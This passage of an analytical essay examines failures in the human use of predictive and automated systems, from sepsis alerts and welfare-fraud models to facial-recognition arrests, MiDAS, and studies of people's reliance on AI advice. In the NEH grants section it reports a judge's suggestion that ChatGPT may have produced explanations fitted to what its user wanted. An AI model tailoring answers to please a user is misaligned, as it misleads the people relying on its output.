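It is hard to say how much harm the model did. The studies counted missed cases and false alarms, but doctors and nurses also look for sepsis themselves, so some of the patients the model missed presumably received treatment in time. The false alarms would have taken up staff time and could have led staff to ignore correct alarms.

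Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. However, performance still varied a great deal between institutions, positive predictive value remained low, and there were still many alerts. A high AUC is compatible with a low positive predictive value because AUC doesn't depend on how rare sepsis is, while positive predictive value does. A manager who had seen only the new AUC would still need to ask how common sepsis is among the patients being scored.

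She would also need to ask whether the testers had counted patients or alerts. The model produces new scores throughout a patient's stay, but many researchers evaluate it once per patient, for instance by the patient's highest score. Nurses respond to alerts one at a time, and several false alerts can concern the same patient. The share of flagged patients who have sepsis can therefore differ from the share of alerts that are correct.

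Hospital managers could have exposed the original problem by asking whether the test cases matched the real ones. They could have found out by running the model for some months without showing staff the alerts, then comparing its warnings with what happened to the patients. Yet health systems commonly adopt such tools without any validation of their own, according to the study of the second version. Requiring managers to understand tests might have changed that, although requiring hospitals to run a local test would have done so more directly.

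### A list of future violent offenders

The same checks can come too late if an undetected programming error has distorted the developer's own figures. In England, a group of police forces worked with the National Crime Agency on the National Data Analytics Solution, which tried to predict serious violence. It aimed to find people already in police records who were likely to commit their first offence of most serious violence within 24 months (National Data Analytics Solution, 2019).

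The team believed that of every 100 people the model marked as high risk, 54 in the West Midlands, or 74 in West Yorkshire, would go on to commit a first such offence with a gun or a knife. A March 2020 briefing, quoted by Futurism, disclosed a coding error in the definition of the training data. In July the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police that it could no longer rely on those rates, and that the true ones were "significantly lower".

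The six questions wouldn't have directly uncovered a coding error, because developers who don't know about an error will give honest but mistaken answers. But the base rate would have given the committee reason for suspicion. The team estimated that 1.9% of the roughly 400,000 people in the records were serious violent offenders, apparently without requiring a first offence or a weapon. A list on which 74% offend has 39 times as many offenders as a random list of the same length, and the original target was narrower, so the real ratio would have been higher. That is possible for a list of only 100 names, but surprising enough to justify asking somebody independent to reproduce it.

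After fixing the error, the team compared five definitions of what the model should predict. It favoured the one with the highest precision (positive predictive value), which dropped the requirements that the offence be the person's first and involve a weapon. A looser definition counts more predictions as correct, so some of the gain came from an easier task. The change also undermined the model's purpose because, as the team acknowledged, many of those at the very top of the new list had already had a lot of contact with the police, and in many cases somebody had already tried to intervene.

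When the committee reviewed another of the project's models, on modern slavery, it asked for a short statement of how many people the model would identify out of a given number, how many of those would be wrongly identified, and how many others it would miss. The July document gives enough figures to do roughly the same for violence. The team suggested a wider "elevated risk" group, for example 2,000 people of whom at least 600 would offend within two years. If they came from the same 400,000, about 1,400 people could be on the list wrongly, while about 7,000 others would commit serious violence without being on it. That is much better than chance, since 2,000 people chosen at random would include about 38 offenders. But with 600 offenders, the list would be right about 30 people in 100, far fewer than 74 in 100.

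The team then proposed combining its list with the police's existing methods. It reconstructed Guardian, a West Midlands scheme that would have picked 65 people, of whom 24 (37%) went on to commit serious violence. The new model also rated 29 of those 65 as elevated risk, and 13 of the 29 (45%) offended. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% interval for 13 out of 29 runs from about 28% to 62%. Concentrating on the 29 would also have missed 11 of the 24 future offenders. The team called the results preliminary and said it would need to rerun the models several times.

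No force ever acted on the predictions, so the harm was mostly wasted work. The police stopped developing the model, and the National Data Analytics Solution (2022) later presented the same committee with a project on violent crime that contained no predictive modelling. The ethics committee could ask for figures before launch, and the team had promised not to use the model until it had heard the committee's concerns and rerun the tests. These safeguards would not have protected the police or the public if the error had emerged a year after the first home visits.

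### Swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service

Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted offenders, and use a tool called OxRec to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, announced that the tool contained swapped formulas and had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate calculated that the tool had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of recommendations. The tool also used variables that could lead to discrimination. The inspectorate told the probation service to repair the tool quickly or suspend it.

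In March 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2026) told members of parliament that the inspectorate had found separate error rates of about 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. These figures would be consistent with "a quarter" if that counts recommendations with either error, since the total would then be between 21% and 27%. Some estimates were too high and others too low, so the errors could have worked against the person being assessed or against public safety. It is much harder to establish how many decisions would have been different, because judges see more than the score.

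All six questions could have had good answers here, and the evidence still would not have applied to the software that probation officers were using. The questions concern the test of a model, and the software did not reproduce that model correctly. An approver also needs to ask whether the system in use is the one that was tested. An office can check this without statistics by entering a few cases for which the designers have supplied the correct scores and comparing the software's results. The managers who introduced the tool were best placed to do this, while a judge reading a recommendation had no reason to suspect the arithmetic behind it.

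Dutch lawyers now disagree about whether a tool like OxRec is AI. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses it to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins under EU law. If OxRec doesn't count as AI, a duty to understand AI might not cover the staff who relied on it, though a wrong score does the same harm either way.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam made the mistake of leaving out a test of the machine-learning model it used from 2017 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, found that the model took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. A high score could lead to a request for bank statements or a home visit in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Some people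 had their benefits cut or stopped, or were told to repay large sums, because of small errors.

The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency likewise confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. The city could have taken the recipients whom investigators had cleared and compared how often the model had flagged men and women, or fluent and less fluent Dutch speakers. Even a high overall accuracy figure would not have shown whether those rates differed.

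In 2021 Rotterdam paused the model. External, government-backed auditors had found that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results, according to the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse and WIRED later used freedom-of-information laws to obtain the model and its training data, and rebuilt the system. They concluded that it was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

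Rotterdam's managers could have asked for the missing test at any time. The city rated the model as high-risk and planned an external committee to supervise it. But *Reexamining benefit recipients*, in the Dutch government's algorithm register, records that the city expected the committee to be in place only at the beginning of 2022, more than four years on and after the pause. A rule requiring managers to understand accuracy figures might not have helped much unless it also required them to learn to ask for figures by group.

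Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that picked out benefit applications for further investigation. It used 15 data points, compared with Rotterdam's 315, and an enforcement employee checked the applications it selected. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city analysed the model for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality before trying it on real applications. The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a council representing the people the model would affect. Members raised concerns about bias and personal data and named variables that could lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes before the pilot began in 2023.

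The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the project's pilot phase, believed that promising early results had vindicated the approach. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot's results as positive on the metrics the project had chosen. The city council, which had concerns similar to the Participatieraad's, still ended the project.

On the city's own account, therefore, Smart Check isn't a case of a live trial exposing a bad model. The councillors rejected a model that had met its developers' criteria. They could reasonably do so without finding a fault in the test, because a project team chooses its metrics and nobody has to accept that those metrics cover everything that matters about investigating people on welfare. Their decision was also easier than the one Rotterdam's officials faced, because their own city had treated the model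 as a pilot and left the final decision to them. Rotterdam had been using its model for about four years by the time its auditors reported.

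## When have people misused a model's output for other reasons?

Ofqual, the hospitals that bought sepsis alerts and the managers in Rotterdam all used systems whose tests were missing or misleading. Other officials have misused a computer's output for reasons that a good test would not have removed, and some of them had a written warning. Some of the systems they used were not machine learning.

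### Facial-recognition arrests

Police facial-recognition software turns a photograph of an unknown person into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for millions of stored photographs. It returns the most similar faces, with a similarity score for each. If the person isn't in the database, every face on the list is someone else's. In *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, a complaint for a man who says police wrongly arrested him, the ACLU of Florida (2026) says that a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

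A large database makes lookalikes likely. The Florida system behind that arrest held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the software mistook one pair of strangers in a million for the same person, a search would produce about 38 false matches and at most a few true ones. This is a more extreme form of the base-rate problem from the benefits office, so an officer who understood it would treat a match as a lead to investigate.

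Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shoplifting he had not committed, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched him to a person in security-camera footage, and a witness then chose his photograph from a lineup. The witness's choice was weak confirmation of the match, because the software had selected Williams for looking like the person in the footage. Police usually choose the other faces in a lineup for their resemblance to the suspect, so an innocent suspect selected this way will tend to look more like the real offender than the others do.

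This case comes closest to simple ignorance. Williams's lawyers say in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no policy on facial recognition and had not trained officers in its dangers. The department said, in a statement quoted in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*, that general policies on technology and identification had applied and that it wrote a specific one after the incident. But in February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match and another lineup.

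The city settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), all officers must learn the new policies. Investigators who use the technology must have more detailed training in its risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.

Most of the other terms work even if the detective has forgotten the training. Police may not hold a lineup based on a match alone, and a match plus a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. Analysts must also record how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but not returned as possible matches. If the database held six photographs of a man and the software returned only one, its failure to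 return the other five is evidence against the match.

The most recent cases suggest why lawyers wanted more than training. The ACLU of Florida's complaint for Robert Dillon quotes a police order, in force since April 2022, that called the results "strictly investigative leads". The order did not specify what evidence officers needed before applying for a warrant. In July 2024, an officer sought a warrant for Dillon over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer there, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The complaint alleges that the officer left out a licence-plate search indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the area.

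In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective over his 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. He likewise alleges that department policy allowed face-recognition matches to serve only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge found good reason to think that the arrest warrant would have been refused if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing.

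US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent six months in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing for $10 million. In Nevada, Reno police arrested Jason Killinger based on a face match from a system run by a casino, not by their department, as Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*.

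By June 2026 the ACLU of Florida counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, more than half of which involved a lineup. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known cases, police had been warned about such results before making the arrest. Both organisations campaign against police use of the technology, and many of the details are allegations that no court has tested. But if the ACLU of Maryland is right about the warnings, most of these officers had been told that a match isn't an identification, and the rules still let them stop looking once they had a named suspect. The judge who signed the warrant usually knew only what the detective had written.

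### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Facial-recognition errors have harmed people one at a time, but the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over more than a decade, many of them for suspected fraud. A parliamentary committee published a report on the affair in December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

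As part of this, the administration used a model from 2013 to score applications for the risk that they were wrong, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), described the model as self-learning and reported that its inputs included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials received no explanation of a high score. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Anyone who had asked for the list of inputs, or for error rates by nationality, could have raised the alarm about the use of nationality.

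But a better model would have done little about what happened after an official opened a file. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the administration demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 would owe the full €10,000. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they could also refuse a payment plan. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childminding agency, and the risk model played no part in that.

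Ministers and members of parliament had demanded a crackdown after a much-publicised fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013, so officials who pursued parents hard were doing what their superiors wanted. In 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax administration wrote that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. Parents who appealed had little chance, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. They needed a court that would consider whether the repayment was proportionate.

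### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency left still less to human judgement. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began issuing fraud findings in October 2013, and until the summer of 2015 it issued many without staff review. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, did not involve fraud. In cases where staff had played some part, about 44% of the findings were wrong.

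The part of MiDAS that accused people followed rules that people had written, not rules learned from past cases. It was therefore not machine learning in the sense used here, although people often cite MiDAS as a failure of AI. According to lawsuits, one of the rules spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in five weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The rule would assign her $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

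MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer had reason to check. If she did not answer within about ten days, the system could treat her silence as proof of fraud. She then owed the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could seize her wages and tax refunds. Many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline for an appeal had passed. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

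Rules that nobody fitted to data have no training data to keep separate from test data, but they can still be tested. If managers had run MiDAS on a few hundred closed claims and compared its findings with those of experienced staff, an error rate anywhere near 93% would have been obvious. Ignorance or indifference was therefore one cause of the failure. Staffing was another, since the state had cut about a third of the agency's workforce around the time the system started, leaving fewer people to check its findings. The agency also received income from the penalties, which gave it little reason to suspect that there were too many of them. As with the Dutch probation tool, a duty that covered only machine learning would not have applied to MiDAS.

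### A chatbot and the humanities grants

The best-documented misuse of a language model by officials took place in the US government in March 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, funds scholars and museums, usually after experts have reviewed their applications. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how the government came to cancel more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million.

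President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. The endowment's staff rated each grant awarded under the previous administration as low, medium, high or not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the president's office, and neither had experience of government or of awarding grants. Fox took the grants that staff had rated "not applicable" and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters.

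Fox did not define DEI and testified that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, and a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs.

By the standards of the six questions, Fox was using ChatGPT as a classifier with a vague label and no test. But he already had something like a test set, because the endowment's staff, who knew the field, had read the same grants for the same purpose and judged that DEI did not apply to them. Every yes from ChatGPT therefore contradicted the staff. Someone trying to measure its accuracy would have counted those answers as probable errors and looked into them, but Fox used them as reasons to cancel grants. He testified that his review was meant to find additional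 grants to terminate, so a tool with many false positives suited that purpose.

Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, objected. He did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT, but he wrote on April 1 that there was no justification for ending a grant when its explanation showed no DEI component. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox had told McDonald the day before that they were under pressure "from the top", which Cavanaugh later described as a tactic to speed things up. McDonald needed no knowledge of machine learning to see that some of the explanations made no sense, but he lacked the power to act on it.

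The termination letters, sent in McDonald's name, said the usual notification process was impossible. Grantees sued, and an injunction froze the terminations while the case continued. In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the Constitution's protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that Fox and Cavanaugh's team had no legal authority to make them. She suggested that ChatGPT may have produced explanations to fit what it inferred the user wanted. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and her ruling did not depend on it.

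### Judges and risk scores

Judges have far more independence than the endowment's chairman, but people have worried that they would defer to a score they did not understand. The leading case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, had rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

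The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had said that other factors would have led to the same sentence. It ruled that a court may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings in any report to the judge that contains a COMPAS score. The warnings state that the developer keeps the calculation secret, that scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular person as dangerous, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders too high. They also state that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population and that the developer did not design the tool for sentencing.

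Two of the warnings are close to questions a judge who understood machine learning would ask about whether the test population matched the real one and whether the tool suited the purpose. The ruling did not explain how much less weight judges should give a score because of the warnings. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because they did not indicate how strong the criticisms were and judges had no means of evaluating them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, and that neither side's lawyers could answer many of its questions. The court had turned down the developer's request to file a brief.

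Later research has found less deference than people had warned of. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions. In the first randomised field trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,891 cases so that the judge either saw the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score built from nine factors, or decided without it. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation in 70% of cases. The rates of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing people did not differ significantly between the two groups.

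The 70% doesn't measure influence, because judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway. The trial also doesn't rule out a small effect. If it had two equal groups and an outcome rate of about 30%, a difference of up to about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Still, other evidence also suggests limited influence. In a laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing tool's influence fell over time, whereas growing dependence would have made it rise.

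Judges can override a tool often and still judge badly. In Virginia, judges gave black offenders longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that a minority outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using relevant facts that it did not have. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Teaching judges how a score performs might therefore help them use it more and distrust it when they should.

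Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think these findings should ease fears that such tools cause automation bias in courts. That is fair for the tools studied, but most of them are simple statistical formulas with a few inputs, and the studies come overwhelmingly from the United States. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also acknowledge that the review covers published research selectively. A language model that summarises a case file or drafts reasons in fluent prose could influence a judge in ways that a score from one to six does not.

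### How much of this was ignorance?

The four kinds of failure outside the courtroom can be sorted by cause, though the entries are matters of judgement and the causes overlap. "Ignorance" here means not understanding how the system was tested or how often it was wrong.

| Case | Ignorance | Incentive or pressure | Workload | Lack of timely appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial-recognition arrests | Contributed | Probably contributed | Unknown | Prolonged the harm |
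| Dutch childcare benefits | Minor | Main cause | Unknown | Main cause |
| MiDAS | Contributed | Contributed | Contributed | Main cause |
| Humanities grants | Minor | Main cause | Minor | Prolonged the harm |

Ignorance was not clearly the main cause in any of the four cases. It mattered most where a single officer had to interpret a match or where managers released an untested system. Incentives were decisive where the people in charge wanted large numbers of suspects or cancellations. Missing or ineffective appeals rarely caused the original errors, but they allowed errors that could have been corrected in weeks to lead to debts and jail terms. The evidence that workload was a cause is the weakest, because it comes mainly from MiDAS and its staff cuts.

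It is not yet clear whether one further case belongs here. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir, whose Maven system the military used in its strikes, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

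The causes are well established for the grants, where the people involved testified under oath, and fairly well established for the Dutch scandal and MiDAS, which inquiries and courts have examined. They are less certain for the arrests, since most of what is known about the officers' reasoning comes from the people suing them.

The table can't show what share of all misuse each reason accounts for, because its cases became famous through lawsuits or inquiries, which look for broken rules and denied rights. The Florida facial-recognition system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and nobody knows how many lead to the arrest of the wrong person who never finds out about the match. Ignorance is also harder to document than pressure. Fox's message to McDonald survives as an exhibit, but a manager who never thought to ask for a test leaves no email about it. Ignorance therefore probably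 accounts for more misuse than the famous cases suggest.

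## Does training make people better at using models?

Some of the officials in the last two sections did not know how often their systems were wrong. Teaching them would have helped only if it changed their decisions. The facial-recognition arrests give some reason to doubt that it would have, since police in most of the known cases had reportedly been warned about such matches. Researchers have tested whether training changes decisions, usually by having people judge a series of cases with advice from a model. The researchers know which advice is wrong, and some participants have had training or extra information.

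### What would count as an improvement?

Suppose a claims officer working alone is right about 60 claims in 100, a model is right about 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right about 48 claims and both be wrong about 8. They will disagree about the other 44, and the model will be right about 32 of those.

If the officer always sticks to her own view, she gets 60 right, and if she always follows the model, she gets 80. If she follows the model in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets 70. She would get 92 if she could tell which of the 44 disagreements the model had wrong.

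A course that only made her more suspicious would therefore move her from 80 towards 60, but it would help if the model were worse than she is. Researchers call the skill she needs "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Many experiments report changes in trust, but trust can rise or fall without this skill improving.

Slides from the 2025 ORIGen workshop on people's reliance on AI give a rule for a single decision. Suppose a correct decision gains R and a mistake loses L. If the model is right with probability Pm, following it gains PmR − (1 − Pm)L on average. If the officer is right with probability Ph, using her own judgement gains PhR − (1 − Ph)L on average.

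The difference between the two is (Pm − Ph)(R + L), so she should follow the model whenever it is more likely to be right than she is, however high the stakes. This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which is often untrue in a benefits office. She also needs to know both probabilities for the claim in front of her, but a test report gives only the model's average accuracy and doesn't measure hers.

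### Short lessons for laypeople

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studies whether teaching laypeople about machine learning changes how they rely on models. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) counts tutorials among the existing remedies for inappropriate reliance and tests a more active lesson, in which people look for a model's mistakes.

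The researchers recruited 324 people online and kept the 234 who passed every attention check. Participants had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. For each review, they gave their own answer, saw the system's verdict with the ten most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They did this for ten reviews, went through eight more, and finished with another ten. The system was right about eight reviews in each batch of ten, but participants did not know this.

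Three of the four groups were trained on the middle eight reviews. They corrected the highlighting where they thought it was misleading, said whether the system's verdict was right, and then learned what they had missed. These groups differed only in whether they saw the system's good work first, its bad work first, or a random mixture. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

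The lesson did not work, and accuracy fell from 67% to 63% in the groups that took it. Before the lesson, participants switched to the system's answer in 38% of cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and in 36% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. After the lesson, they switched in 30% and 39% of these cases, respectively. The figures for wrong advice are rough, because the system made only two mistakes in each batch.

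He, Bharos and Gadiraju suspect that the lesson exposed people to the system's weaknesses too early. The system was wrong about half of the reviews in the lesson but a fifth of the others. That was an odd choice for participants who already trusted the system too little. They guessed that it was right about less than 60% of the reviews. Across both batches, all four groups averaged 64%, while anyone who always copied the system would have scored 80%. The quarter of participants who did worst on the first batch had the most to gain from the advice, but they thought the system was right less than half the time.

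It is less clear that the lesson did harm. The researchers found no significant difference when they compared the change between batches across all four groups, including the one without a lesson. Tiredness may explain some of the fall, since sessions planned for 30 minutes took 51 on average.

Other lessons teach people about the task itself. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested tutorials on the same problem of fake reviews. Some participants found the tutorial useful but could not understand why the model treated particular words as signs of a fake. Neither the guidelines for spotting fakes nor a statement of the model's accuracy significantly changed how much people trusted it. But He, Bharos and Gadiraju, who borrowed the guidelines, credit them with large improvements in people's performance. In the rule above, such guidelines raise Ph, the officer's own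 chance of being right, without changing her estimate of the model.

The clearest success came from training people on one particular model. MIT News describes a system that creates a lesson on when to trust an AI, using data from a person working with that AI on a task. On an image prediction task, the lesson raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by about 5%. Telling people when to trust it, without the practice, made their performance worse. Like a test of a model, the lesson applies only to the model and the cases used to prepare it, so the benefits office might have to repeat it whenever the supplier updated the software.

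In *Misplaced Trust*, a study of 175 adults, Suresh and colleagues (2020) found that even people with a good knowledge of machine learning followed a model's wrong recommendations on tasks that they usually got right by themselves. The tasks were comparing the sizes of large crowds and identifying similar-looking animals. Some of these people followed wrong recommendations after seeing information that indicated the model's confidence was very low, although they had the expertise to understand it. Suresh and colleagues concluded that skill in mathematics and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning.

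The ORIGen workshop slides summarise research pointing the other way, in which people with low AI literacy rely on AI more, and too much. Both findings could be true if knowledge reduces over-reliance without preventing it. But people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in education and confidence, so comparing the two groups does not show how a required course would affect the people who take it.

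These experiments all used low-stakes tasks, and most were done before the spread of chatbots. Suresh and colleagues could not be sure that their online participants were paying attention. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?*, a review, criticises the field for largely neglecting realistic decisions. A detective who may send someone to jail has more reason to think carefully than a participant who earns five pence for each correct answer about a hotel. He also has a caseload and a supervisor, which no experiment of this kind reproduces.

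### Does it help to understand the accuracy figure?

A lesson in machine-learning literacy would spend much of its time on what a test score means. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) described as relatively neglected the question of whether people understand how a model's score on held-out data relates to its performance after deployment. Its experiments with laypeople measured trust both by what people said and by how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. These measures can differ, because somebody can report little trust in a model and still copy its answers.

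He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain an AI system's stated accuracy. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but the researchers concluded that better understanding does not necessarily lead people to rely on a system more appropriately or to perform better with it.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because an officer who knows that the model is right about 80 claims in 100 still doesn't know whether it is right about this one. Unless she has some other clue, the best she can do is rely on whichever has been right more often, the model or her own judgment.

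Extra information can also have the wrong effect. Suresh and colleagues gave participants four types of information about the system, and all four increased their trust in its recommendations. They advise designers to provide a little relevant information rather than a lot.

Knowing a model's accuracy seems to be more useful when people also know their own. In three experiments, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback so they could judge their own skill. People who could compare the two relied on the algorithm selectively. That fits the rule above, which needs both the model's and the person's probability of being right. Few offices collect the second, so a claims officer may work for years without learning how many of her decisions were right.

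These findings apply to people who act on single cases. The director who decides whether to buy the model should look at its average accuracy. The finding that front-line users do little with an accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence against teaching approvers to read one.

### Three trials with doctors

The closest evidence on trained professionals comes from three randomised trials of doctors in Pakistan, run by researchers in Lahore. In each, doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions, called vignettes. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

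The earliest trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty licensed doctors first completed training in AI, including language models specifically. The researchers then randomly chose which of them could consult GPT-4o as well as the usual resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups spent about the same time on each case.

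The researchers wrote that this underscored the critical need for AI education. But both groups had taken the training, so the gap measures the value of access to the model, and the doctors may or may not have needed the training to get that value. The model alone beat the doctors who used it by 11.5 points, so even trained doctors lost some of its benefit by overruling it or not consulting it.

Other trials are a weak substitute for the missing comparison. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave American doctors access to GPT-4 but did not test any training. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, the median was 76% for doctors with the model, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for the model alone. The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 points, with an interval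 from −4 to 8. Trained doctors in Pakistan gained 27 points, but their larger gain may not be due to training.

But without any help, the American doctors scored 74% and the Pakistani doctors 43%, so the Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve. The cases and the version of the model differed too. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors in the United States on choosing treatments and next steps for patients instead of diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it. The benefit of access evidently changes with the task, and any effect of training can't be separated from the other differences between the trials.

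Having the model available helps when the model is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested how wrong suggestions affected 44 doctors. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

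Doctors given sound suggestions scored 84.9%, and those given the mixture scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

Those averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the second group's cases came with sound suggestions. If both groups did equally well on cases with sound suggestions, the second group must have been right in about 62% of the cases with wrong ones, since the average of 90.5% and 62% is roughly 76%. A wrong suggestion would then have lowered their accuracy by nearly 29 points. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who never looked at a suggestion could not have been misled by it, so the loss was presumably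 larger among those who did.

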